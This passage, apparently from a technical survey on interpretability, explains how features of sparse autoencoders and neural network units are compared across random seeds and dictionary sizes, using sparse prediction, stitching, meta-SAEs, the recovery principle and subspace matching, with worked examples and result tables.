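When the prediction uses only one term, a split and a rotation look the same, as they did in nearest-neighbour matching. Adding a second term lets us tell them apart, but only if we predict in both directions. Rotated features can rebuild each other either way, whereas the children of a split can rebuild the parent but not vice versa.

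Splitting and composition involve the same three directions and produce the same residuals, so the residuals can't show which one occurred. To tell the two apart, we can predict codes instead, replacing $a$ and each $b_j$ in the formula with the feature's codes on a shared set of inputs. If $a_2$ has split, its code is proportional to the sum of the codes of $b_2$ and $b_3$, so the prediction needs both. If $b_2$ and $b_3$ are always active together and equally strong, either one alone predicts the code of $a_2$.

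### Four image networks

The method goes back to Li, Yosinski and colleagues, who compared neurons in *Convergent Learning* (2015), ten years before the current work on SAE seeds. They trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four used the design of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another.

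Li and colleagues first paired units in two of the networks by the correlation between their activations, using both nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching. Many units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, especially in the deeper layers. These units might be unique to one network, but Li and colleagues suggested that the two networks might instead cover the same subspace with different numbers of filters. For example, one network might use six filters to cover the subspace of human faces where the other uses five. One-to-one matching would then pair five of the six with similar filters and the sixth with an almost unrelated one.

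To test this, they predicted each unit in one network as a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of the other, with an L1 penalty on the weights. One-to-one matching is a special case of this model in which each unit has a single nonzero weight and no two units share a partner.

| Layer | Units with no partner above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, penalty of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
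| conv1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| conv2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| conv3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| conv4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| conv5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of 0.001 set most of the weights to zero but hardly raised the error. With the penalties that Li and colleagues judged best, a prediction used an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. They concluded that some units in these layers are important enough for different networks to relearn individually, while other information is spread over small groups of units. If accurate prediction had required nearly all the units, the networks would have shared only the space that all their units span together.

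The small groups explain less of the variation than these averages suggest. The strongest penalty gave errors of about 0.5 in every layer, which is roughly the error from predicting nothing. The 4.7-unit predictions in conv1 had an error of 0.235, so on this scale they missed nearly half of the variation. The 2.5-unit predictions in conv2 missed more than three-quarters. A few units could match the dense prediction in conv2 partly because the dense prediction was also poor.

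In conv3 to conv5, even predictions without a penalty were little better than no prediction, and Li and colleagues could not say why. The deeper layers may differ between networks, or the fitting procedure may have failed. In conv3, a small penalty lowered the error from 0.434 to 0.383, which is some evidence that the fitting failed, because a penalty should not lower the error on the fitted data if the optimisation has finished. The high errors in these layers are therefore weak evidence that the networks learned different things.

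### Groups on both sides

Six filters against five is a many-to-many relation, and predicting one unit at a time doesn't identify the groups. Li and colleagues tried two ways to find them. The first starts from the matrix $W$ of prediction weights and builds a larger matrix that covers the units of both networks:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I & W \\ W^{\top} & I \end{pmatrix}$$

*Hierarchical agglomerative clustering* joins the two units with the largest weight between them into a group. It then repeats this, using the average weight between groups, until all the units are in a single group, which produces a tree. In conv1, most of the lowest branches joined one unit from each network, and slightly higher ones held small groups, such as four units from each.

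The second method, *spectral clustering*, uses correlations both within and between the networks. It treats units as nodes in a graph and links pairs whose correlation exceeds a threshold. If $C$ is the matrix of link strengths and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the eigenvectors of $D - C$ with the smallest eigenvalues are nearly constant within strongly linked groups. The method therefore groups units that have similar entries in these eigenvectors. One group in conv2 contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects.

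Grouping features can reveal agreement that sparse prediction misses, whichever SAE is used to predict the other. In the earlier construction from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two SAEs build the same direction $v$ from different pairs of features, each at 60° to $v$. Predicting any of these features from the other SAE's pair recovers only the part along $v$ and leaves a squared residual of 0.75. Spectral clustering on code correlations would put all four features in one group, because they are active on the same inputs with equal codes.

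A clustering method returns groups whether or not the data contain any. Li and colleagues started with 40 groups in conv1 and 100 in each later layer, and some of the final groups contained units from only one network. High correlations also don't guarantee that the two halves of a group span the same subspace, so that has to be tested separately.

### Do the children cover the parent's inputs?

A simpler test of codes ignores their size and asks only where features are active. Call the inputs on which a feature is active its *firing set*. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines a split in these terms. With $S_p$ for the parent's firing set and $S_1$ to $S_k$ for the children's,

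$$S_p \approx S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_k, \qquad S_i \cap S_j \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } i \ne j$$

This gives three quantities to measure: the share of the parent's inputs that the children cover (*recall*), the share of the children's combined inputs that belong to the parent (*precision*), and how much the children overlap. In the seven-feature example, $b_2$ and $b_3$ cover the inputs of $a_2$ exactly, with no overlap. The rotated features $b_4$ and $b_7$ also have perfect recall, since together they cover the half circle on which $a_3$ is active, so recall alone cannot distinguish this rotation from a split. Precision and overlap can, because $b_4$ and $b_7$ are also active on another quarter of the circle and overlap on half of the inputs of $a_3$.

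To find suitable children in a large dictionary, one can use a greedy method from Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched SAE features to concepts that people had labelled in images, but a parent's firing set could take the place of a concept. The method first picks the feature whose firing set best matches the target. It removes the inputs this feature covers, picks the best match for the rest, and continues until another feature no longer improves the match between the combined firing sets and the target. The main experiments allowed at most three features. The measure of a match is the $F_1$ score:

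$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing each feature with a variant that gives more weight to precision, because later features can fill gaps in recall but can't undo false activations. Across four types of SAE, groups found this way consistently matched the concepts better than single features did. Part of any such score comes from chance, and larger dictionaries increase that part by offering more candidates. Even an SAE with random weights scores higher as it grows, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE from that of the trained one.

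Taking the union of firing sets also limits what the method can represent. Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with the concept "striped belly", which might be divided between a feature for stripes and one for bellies. The union of those two covers everything striped and every belly. Striped bellies are only the inputs on which both features fire, so the example shows composition rather than a split.

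A good match between two feature sets may not reflect what the features respond to. Klotz and colleagues edited images to change one attribute, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off in response. For TopK SAEs trained on bird photographs, matching scores rose until the dictionary reached 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply.

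Other work identifies parents by measuring the share of the child's inputs on which the parent is also active. *Tree SAE* shows that this measure, *activation coverage*, can wrongly link pairs of features from the same dictionary. One feature with no apparent meaning was active on 20% of tokens and so fully covered many unrelated features. Another responded mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it fully covered a feature for political terms. The paper therefore also requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with a linear probe trained to detect the child's inputs. The political feature failed this test, while two genuine children of the time feature passed.

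### Sparse prediction between SAE seeds

Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, used the greedy search to compare TopK SAEs trained from six different seeds on two successive layers of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 16,384 features. For each feature, the search rebuilt the decoder direction, and separately the encoder row, from up to 32 features of another seed, using only nonnegative weights. It stopped early once the prediction was as good as a single match with a cosine of 0.9 (a squared residual of 0.19). Only 20% of decoder directions reached this level with one feature.

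Karl Li then measured how much the predictions preserve of an *attribution graph*, a table of how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. After translating one seed's graph into the features of another, one-to-one matching reproduced 22% of its squared size and sparse prediction 57%. The result depended heavily on the cap:

| Maximum features per prediction | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
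|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the graph reproduced | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Each doubling of the cap added another 5 to 9 percentage points to this share. If most differences between seeds were clean splits into two or three children, the share should have leveled off after a few terms. Many features therefore seem to correspond to broad mixtures of features in the other seed, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a parent and its children.

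Adding terms can improve a prediction even when the features don't correspond. Pythia-70M has a 512-dimensional residual stream, so a dictionary of 16,384 features has many more directions than it needs to build any vector. Even if those directions were random, the best one would account for about 3% of a given direction's squared length, and 32 chosen greedily would together account for roughly half. A prediction with many terms is therefore weak evidence of a match until we compare it with one from a dictionary that has no true counterparts.

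Karl Li's predictions beat every random map that used the same number of predictors for each feature, chosen at random, with refitted weights. This is a fairly weak control because the random predictors are chosen without searching the dictionary for the best candidates. Karl Li also included a fairer control, which runs the full search on a randomly rotated copy of the other dictionary. Lim and colleagues used the same baseline for matching.

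The experiment also shows why codes matter. For features active in the first seed, the translated graph reproduced 85% of the original when it could use every feature of the second seed, but 47% when it could use only those active on the same inputs. The predictions had put much of their weight on inactive features. Most of these had narrowly missed the TopK cutoff, since adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to it recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. An auditor who replaced an old alarm feature with its predicted children might therefore find that some of them are inactive when the alarm should go off, even though their directions add up correctly.

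### Decoys, negative weights and strict definitions

Sparse prediction can also choose the wrong features. Suppose run B of the seven-feature example had an extra feature $c = 0.8a_2 + 0.6e_6$, which has a cosine of 0.8 to $a_2$. The greedy search would pick $c$ first, because each true child has a cosine of only 0.707. With a cap of two, it would then add one child and stop at a squared residual of 0.26, although the two children alone would give 0. The lasso also gives $c$ some weight at any penalty low enough to keep a feature. Checking every pair would avoid the mistake, but a dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion triples.

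In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) did check every pair of true features, using synthetic data with 256 known directions in 64 dimensions. He counted a learned feature as a merge of two true ones if it lay within 0.05 of a weighted sum of them, with both weights at least 0.1, and its cosine with each was at most 0.9. By this definition, $a_2$ is a merge of $b_2$ and $b_3$. None of the 200 trained SAEs contained a merge, even when half or more of the true features came in pairs where one never occurred without the other.

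That doesn't mean the SAEs had learned clean features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the median true direction had a best cosine of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with any learned feature. The test allows a squared residual of 0.0025, compared with Karl Li's 0.19. It also considers only two terms, so it would usually miss a mixture of three true directions. Plascencia counts a split only when two learned features each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same true direction. This criterion finds near-duplicates, which appeared in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 features, but it would miss the perpendicular children of $a_2$.

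Negative weights can make a prediction more accurate than any reconstruction an SAE could make from the same features. In the earlier absorption example, one run has perpendicular general and specific features $g$ and $s$, and the other has $g$ and the mixture $m = (g + s)/\sqrt{2}$. With unrestricted weights, the second run predicts $s$ perfectly as $\sqrt{2}\,m - g$. But an SAE's codes can't be negative, so it can't subtract $g$. With nonnegative weights, the best prediction of $s$ uses $m$ alone and has a squared residual of 0.5. Karl Li's restriction to nonnegative weights is therefore right for SAEs, and a large gap between restricted and unrestricted predictions may point to absorption.

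When we predict codes, we also have to score the predictions on inputs that weren't used in the fit. A rare feature may be active on only 20 of the fitted inputs, and among thousands of candidates, a few will be active on many of the same inputs by chance. Testing on new text exposes these chance overlaps, but it doesn't rule out features that regularly occur together for other reasons. For example, a feature for legal citations might help predict a feature for judges' names without being part of it. Comparing decoder directions would usually reveal this. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* combines both kinds of evidence by predicting contributions and scoring the results by ablation on held-out images. Groups of features did only slightly better in this test than single matches.

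## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Splits should be most common when one dictionary is much larger than the other, because the larger one has more features available. The two most detailed comparisons of this kind reach opposite conclusions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields the basic units of a model's activations. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that such units exist and that larger dictionaries recover more of them.

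### Stitching a feature into a smaller SAE

A larger dictionary may contain new information, or it may express the same information with more features. To tell these apart, Leask and colleagues use *SAE stitching*. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions, so we can add a contribution from another SAE trained on the same activations:

1. Take one feature from the larger SAE, keeping its encoder row and decoder direction unchanged.
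2. Add its contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction on every input.
3. Compare the mean squared error before and after.

Leask and colleagues call the feature *novel* if the error falls, because it supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. They call it a *reconstruction feature* if the error rises, because the combined SAE then represents the same thing twice.

Testing every combination of features would take too long, so they use a feature's highest cosine with any feature in the smaller dictionary to predict whether inserting it will help. A simple case shows where the threshold should be. Suppose the larger SAE reconstructs an activation $v$ of length one exactly, with a single feature along $v$. The smaller SAE uses a single feature with direction $d$, whose cosine with $v$ is $c$. Its best reconstruction is $c\,d$, with a squared error of $1 - c^2$. Inserting the larger SAE's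 feature changes the reconstruction to $v + c\,d$ and the squared error to $c^2$. This lowers the error only if $c^2$ is below one half, so $c$ must be below 0.707.

Leask and colleagues applied the test to eight ReLU SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, trained with an L1 penalty on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. In an earlier post on the experiment, Bussmann and Leask inserted each feature of the 1,536-feature SAE into the 768-feature one:

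| Best cosine with the smaller SAE | Features | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

A threshold of 0.7 correctly predicts the direction of the change for 80% of the features. This threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary, is almost exactly the value the calculation gives. The calculation assumes that only one feature of the smaller SAE contributes to reconstructing $v$. If three perpendicular features together reconstruct $v$ exactly, each may have a cosine of only 0.577 with $v$, yet inserting another feature along $v$ would still raise the error. Cases like this may help explain why the best threshold for the Gemma Scope SAEs was lower, at 0.4.

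One of the novel features was active on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE, with a cosine of 0.35, was active on words such as "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. Inserting all 657 features with low cosines into the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Random seeds alone are unlikely to explain so many novel features, since 94% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7 when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size.

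However, a novel feature in this sense may still be part of a split. For example, when a parent feature splits evenly into three perpendicular children, each child falls below the threshold. Inserting one child lowers the squared error on that child's inputs from 0.67 to 0.33, so the child counts as novel even though the parent was already active on those inputs.

### Swapping groups

Reconstruction features can't simply be added to the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues swap them in for their counterparts there. They link every pair of features, one from each SAE, whose cosine similarity is above the threshold. Features connected by a chain of links form a group, and they replace all of a group's features from the smaller SAE with all of its features from the larger one.

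This rule works well on the seven-feature example at a threshold of 0.70. It links $a_1$ with $b_1$, groups $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $b_3$, and groups $a_3$ to $a_6$ with $b_4$ to $b_7$. Only $a_7$ has no links. The groups show the identity, the split, the rotation and the absence, which no pairing of single features could do. At a threshold of 0.71, though, only the link between $a_1$ and $b_1$ remains, as with matching in pairs.

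In the GPT-2 SAEs, most individual swaps raised the error, but nearly all reduced the number of active features per input. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from the 768-feature SAE to one with 12,288 features by inserting novel features and then swapping groups. Some groups were ordinary splits, but in others one feature of the larger SAE was linked to several in the smaller one, which suggests composition.

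Bussmann and Leask also tried adding novel features without swapping any groups. They collected these features from SAEs of increasing size and retrained the decoder. The resulting stitched SAE had 40,214 features and reconstructed activations better than the original SAE with 98,304. But the comparison isn't fair, because the stitched SAEs have many more active features per input. One with 10,485 features had about 110 active on average, compared with 44 for the original SAE with 12,288.

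### Meta-SAEs

If larger dictionaries contain composed features, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues did this with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. It rewrites each direction as a sum of a few *meta-features*. This resembles sparse prediction, except that the meta-SAE also learns the directions it uses as predictors.

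Their main meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-features and used an average of four to rebuild each direction in the 49,152-feature GPT-2 SAE. For example, it decomposed a feature for the Android operating system into meta-features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether such decompositions make sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick that feature from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

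The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain less than a tenth of the variance in a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the decoder directions share structure. But almost half of the variance remains unexplained, so most features contain something that their meta-features don't capture.

Many meta-features also resembled features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE of about that size and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. The larger dictionary's features are therefore partly combinations of features that a smaller dictionary learns directly.

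Leask and colleagues define *canonical units* as a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). They conclude that smaller SAEs are incomplete and larger ones are not atomic, so no single size gives canonical units. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task, but note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

How easily features decompose also depends on training. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained a small meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalised the main SAE's decoder directions when the meta-SAE could easily rebuild them. Automated interpretability scores rose by 7.6%, and the SAE's reconstructions raised the language model's loss by 3.1%.

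### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues assume that canonical units do exist. In their model, every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set of $M$ *atoms*, weighted by nonnegative codes. If the codes vary enough, the atoms are the only efficient dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly, because any other exact dictionary must have at least $M$ features or need at least $2K$ active features on some inputs.

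Real dictionaries may have far fewer features than there are atoms. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of atom $i$, the share of inputs on which it is active, and number the atoms from most to least prevalent. The *recovery principle* states that a dictionary of $m$ features recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the total prevalence of all the atoms after the first $m$. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries recover a longer *prefix* of the list, starting with the most prevalent atoms. The theorem requires the dictionary to allow $K$ active features per input and to have a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that no atom always occurs with another, but a second theorem covers children that occur only with their parents.

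The theorem's guarantee is weak. If prevalence falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers fewer than 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 features. In simulations with known atoms, trained SAEs recovered many more than the theorem guarantees.

The principle leads to three predictions:

- Many features of a small dictionary recur in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different data share the features that are prevalent in both.
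- Large enough dictionaries contain both parents and their children.

The last prediction implies that features don't always become more specific as dictionaries grow. In an example from Peng and colleagues, every input contains a "pet" atom plus either "cat" or "dog", and the three atoms are perpendicular and equally strong. With one feature, the best direction is (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6, which is active on every pet. With two, the best directions are (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2, and neither is active on every pet. With three, the dictionary can represent pet, cat and dog separately, so it again has a parent feature that is active on every pet. Peng and colleagues call this *mesoscale splitting* because the parent is missing only at intermediate sizes.

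### Tests on up to 131,072 features

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on Gemini Embedding 2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Nemotron, with 4,096. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million embeddings from each model, using dictionary sizes that doubled repeatedly from 512 to 131,072. The number of active features, $k$, rose with dictionary size from 32 to 128.

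For the first prediction, they compared each dictionary separately with every larger one, using maximum-cardinality matching on decoder directions with a threshold of 0.7. A feature is *persistent* if it has a partner in every comparison. The last column of the table gives the share matched between two Gemini SAEs of the same size but with different seeds:

| Dictionary size | Larger dictionaries | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched between seeds |
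|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

For the Gemini dictionary with 32,768 features, persistence is only six percentage points below agreement between seeds, so changing the size seems to reduce agreement only slightly more than changing the seed does. The gap is much wider for 512 features. When the researchers matched codes by correlation instead of matching directions, 59.7% of the features in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary and 66.4% in Nemotron's were persistent.

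Persistent features also tended to be more prevalent, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80–92% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

The test of the second prediction compared dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on five mixtures of data. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across mixtures. The principal components of the same data, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they explain, had a median match rate of 1% and a maximum of 15%. Most pairs of mixtures had some data in common, but two pairs had none. Results barely changed under a stricter rule that counts a match only if neither feature has another candidate above the threshold, so few of these matches were choices between several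 similar children.

To test the third prediction, the researchers used categories with known parents from three hierarchies: words grouped by their first letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological group. For each category, they looked for the single feature that best identified it and scored that feature on held-out examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest for dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features.

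The letter "a" shows a parent disappearing and returning. The table gives the share of words with each beginning on which the best feature for "starts with a" was active:

| Dictionary size | $k$ | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The two larger dictionaries also had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest also had a parent feature that covered nearly all the words. It contained 114,762 pairs like this, in which one feature was active on at least 70% of the inputs that activated another, more specific feature. One chain of these pairs runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

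But $k$ changed along with dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues also set $k$ to 128 for the smaller dictionaries, the dip in the parent's score disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. If so, the parent for "a" may have returned because of the larger $k$ rather than the larger dictionary.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from asking different questions. Leask and colleagues ask what share of the *larger* dictionary was already in the smaller one, while Peng and colleagues ask what share of the *smaller* dictionary survives in the larger. In the GPT-2 comparison, 43% of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features had low cosines with the smaller dictionary's features. All 768 of the smaller dictionary's features could still have survived, because they would account for at most half of the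 larger dictionary. Both groups agree that small dictionaries are incomplete.

They disagree about whether the features of large dictionaries are atomic, and the type of SAE matters here. As in absorption, an L1 penalty favours the combined features of the pet example even if the dictionary has room for "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, because one active code adds less to the penalty than two. TopK does not favour combined features when $k$ is large enough. The average number of active features in Leask and colleagues' SAEs stayed between 42 and 44 for dictionaries of 3,072 features or more, whereas Peng and colleagues quadrupled $k$ over their range of sizes.

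*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) also explains splitting as a way for an optimal dictionary to represent a hierarchy, with one feature for each lowest-level category. It treats absorption as a split in which one of those categories is "none of the others". On this account, adding features does not necessarily restore the parent feature.

The pet example also shows how each test would treat a larger dictionary that keeps the parent and adds the children. The smaller dictionary has the single feature (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6, with a squared error of 0.5 on every input, and cats and dogs are equally common:

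| Measurement | Larger dictionary keeps the parent (pet, cat, dog) | Larger dictionary splits it (pet + cat, pet + dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction cosine with the small feature | 0.816 | 0.866 |
| Best code cosine with the small feature | 1 | 0.707 |
| Mean squared error after inserting one feature | 1.5 for pet, 0.5 for cat or dog | 1.0 for either |
| Mean squared error after replacing the small feature with all the larger dictionary's features | 0 | 0 |
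| Active features per input after that replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Cosine between the larger dictionary's features | 0 | 0.5 |

Stitching would classify "pet" as a reconstruction feature with a single counterpart. It would classify "cat" and "dog" as novel because their cosines with the small dictionary's feature are only 0.408, even though inserting either one alone leaves the error unchanged. The comparison would therefore show no split. A meta-SAE could not extract a shared part from these three directions because they are perpendicular, whereas the split features share the "pet" direction.

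Measuring persistence by direction doesn't distinguish these dictionaries, and the split one scores higher. By the formula for split directions, any number of children this close together will pass a threshold of 0.7, so some of the features counted as persistent may have split. Codes are a better test, because an even split into three or more children fails the same threshold. About 60–66% of features in the dictionaries of 4,096 also persisted when measured by codes, so splits of this kind probably don't account for most of the persistence.

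Decomposition alone can't show which dictionary is more basic either. Leask and colleagues built features of a large dictionary from those of a smaller one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse when they rebuilt a "transform" feature of the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary from 17 features of the largest one, with a squared error of 0.05. The main parts included features for transformation in general, the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers. If one dictionary is more basic, decomposition should work much better in one direction. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, "blue" and "square" add up exactly to "blue square", but rebuilding "blue" from the best nonnegative sum of the nine combined features leaves a squared residual of 0.25.

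To distinguish the two views, researchers could train ReLU and TopK SAEs of many sizes on the same activations, keep $k$ large and constant in the TopK runs, and track parents by their codes. If the atomic theory is right, parents in the TopK runs should persist alongside their children, and meta-SAEs should explain less of the decoder directions as dictionaries grow. Evidence that parents keep disappearing and large dictionaries still decompose into shared parts would support Leask and colleagues' view.

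Some early evidence supports the atomic theory. Among 22 Gemini features for words starting with "a", the median cosine between decoder directions fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 features to 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072. The features in the larger dictionary therefore had much less in common for a meta-SAE to find. However, $k$ also doubled between the two dictionaries, so the drop may not be due to size alone.

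A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a defender of the theory could always say that the dictionary or $k$ was too small. Dictionary size alone doesn't obviously explain the GPT-2 results, since the SAE that Leask and colleagues decomposed had 64 features per dimension, more than the 43 in the largest Gemini dictionary. To rule out the possibility that $k$ was too small, researchers would need a way to choose $k$ that doesn't depend on whether the resulting features look atomic.

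## Subspace matching

Subspace matching compares groups of features, whereas sparse prediction rebuilds one feature at a time. Comparing groups suits cases where two runs divide the same region differently. The *span* of a group is the set of all weighted sums of its directions, with weights of either sign, and two groups match when their spans are the same. In the seven-feature example, the rotated groups $a_3$ to $a_6$ and $b_4$ to $b_7$ match because both span the plane of $e_4$ and $e_5$.

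### Principal angles and overlap

The angle between two lines generalizes to $m$ *principal angles* between two subspaces of dimension $m$. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair that formed the first, and so on. For example, two planes that share a line and are tilted 60° from each other have principal angles of 0° and 60°.

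To compute the angles, choose perpendicular vectors of length one that span each subspace and put them in the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. The singular values of $Q_A^{\top} Q_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The matrix $P_A = Q_A Q_A^{\top}$ is a *projector*, which replaces any vector with the nearest vector in the subspace. The *overlap* of the two subspaces is the average squared cosine:

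$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_A P_B)}{m} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the two tilted planes it is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. The overlap depends only on the subspaces, so rotating a group of features within its subspace doesn't change it.

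If the subspaces have different dimensions, the number of principal angles equals the smaller dimension. Dividing the sum of squared cosines by that number gives 1 whenever the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. Some papers average the cosines without squaring them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does this when comparing the subspaces that a Llama model uses for variables in different tasks. This method would give the tilted planes 0.75 instead of 0.625.

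In the seven-feature example, each dictionary spans five dimensions. The two spans share the four directions $e_1$, $(e_2+e_3)/\sqrt{2}$, $e_4$ and $e_5$. The remaining direction is $e_6$ in run A and $(e_2-e_3)/\sqrt{2}$ in run B, which are perpendicular. The five cosines are therefore 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the overlap is 0.8.

That sounds like good agreement, but it is the lowest value possible. Any two five-dimensional subspaces of a six-dimensional space share at least four dimensions. The average for random subspaces is the larger dimension divided by the dimension of the whole space, here 5/6. The table applies the same measure to each relation separately, dividing by the smaller dimension:

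| Features compared | Dimensions | Overlap | Random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $b_1$ (identity) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| $a_2$ and $b_2$, $b_3$ (split) | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| $a_3$ to $a_6$ and $b_4$ to $b_7$ (rotation) | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| $a_7$ and all of run B (absence) | 1 and 5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| All of run A and all of run B | 5 and 5 | 0.8 | 0.83 |

For real SAEs, comparing whole dictionaries with subspace matching is pointless. A dictionary of 16,384 features on GPT-2 will normally span all 768 dimensions, so any two such dictionaries have an overlap of 1, even if one of them is random. Subspace matching is useful only for groups of features that span a small part of the space, and someone has to choose those groups.

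### Maximum and simple matches

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, developed a way to find matching groups of neurons without choosing the groups in advance. They compared image networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. As in soft matching, they represented each neuron $v$ by a vector $\mathbf{z}_v$ of its outputs on shared inputs, which they called its *activation vector*. The next layer computes weighted sums of these outputs, so if the activation vectors of two groups have the same span, the next layer can compute the same weighted sums from either group.

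Let $X$ be a group of neurons in one network and $Y$ a group in the other. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, they form an *ε-approximate match* if

$$\operatorname{dist}(\mathbf{z}_x, \operatorname{span}(\mathbf{z}_Y)) \le \varepsilon\,\|\mathbf{z}_x\| \ \text{ for every } x \in X, \qquad \operatorname{dist}(\mathbf{z}_y, \operatorname{span}(\mathbf{z}_X)) \le \varepsilon\,\|\mathbf{z}_y\| \ \text{ for every } y \in Y$$

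At $\varepsilon = 0$ the two spans must be equal. For a single pair of neurons, a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.71.

Combining two matches always gives another match, because adding neurons to a group can only enlarge its span. So there is a single largest match, the *maximum match*, which contains all the others. A *simple match* is one that isn't a union of smaller matches, and Wang and colleagues prove that every match is a union of simple ones. Many simple matches between single neurons would mean that the networks agree neuron by neuron, but if all the simple matches are large, only large groups of neurons correspond.

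A pruning algorithm finds the maximum match:

1. Start with all the neurons of both networks.
2. Remove every neuron of the first network that is too far from the span of the second network's remaining neurons.
3. Do the same for the second network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to remove.

The algorithm never removes a neuron that belongs to a match, because the neurons that account for it are still present. The neurons left at the end satisfy the definition of a match, so they form the maximum match.

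The same algorithm works on decoder directions. In the seven-feature example with $\varepsilon = 0$, it runs as follows:

| Pass | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | $a_7$ | It is perpendicular to every feature in run B |
| Run B | $b_2$, $b_3$ | Run A can build only their sum, not either one alone |
| Run A | $a_2$ | It needs $b_2$ and $b_3$, which are gone |
| Run B | none | Every remaining feature lies in the other span |

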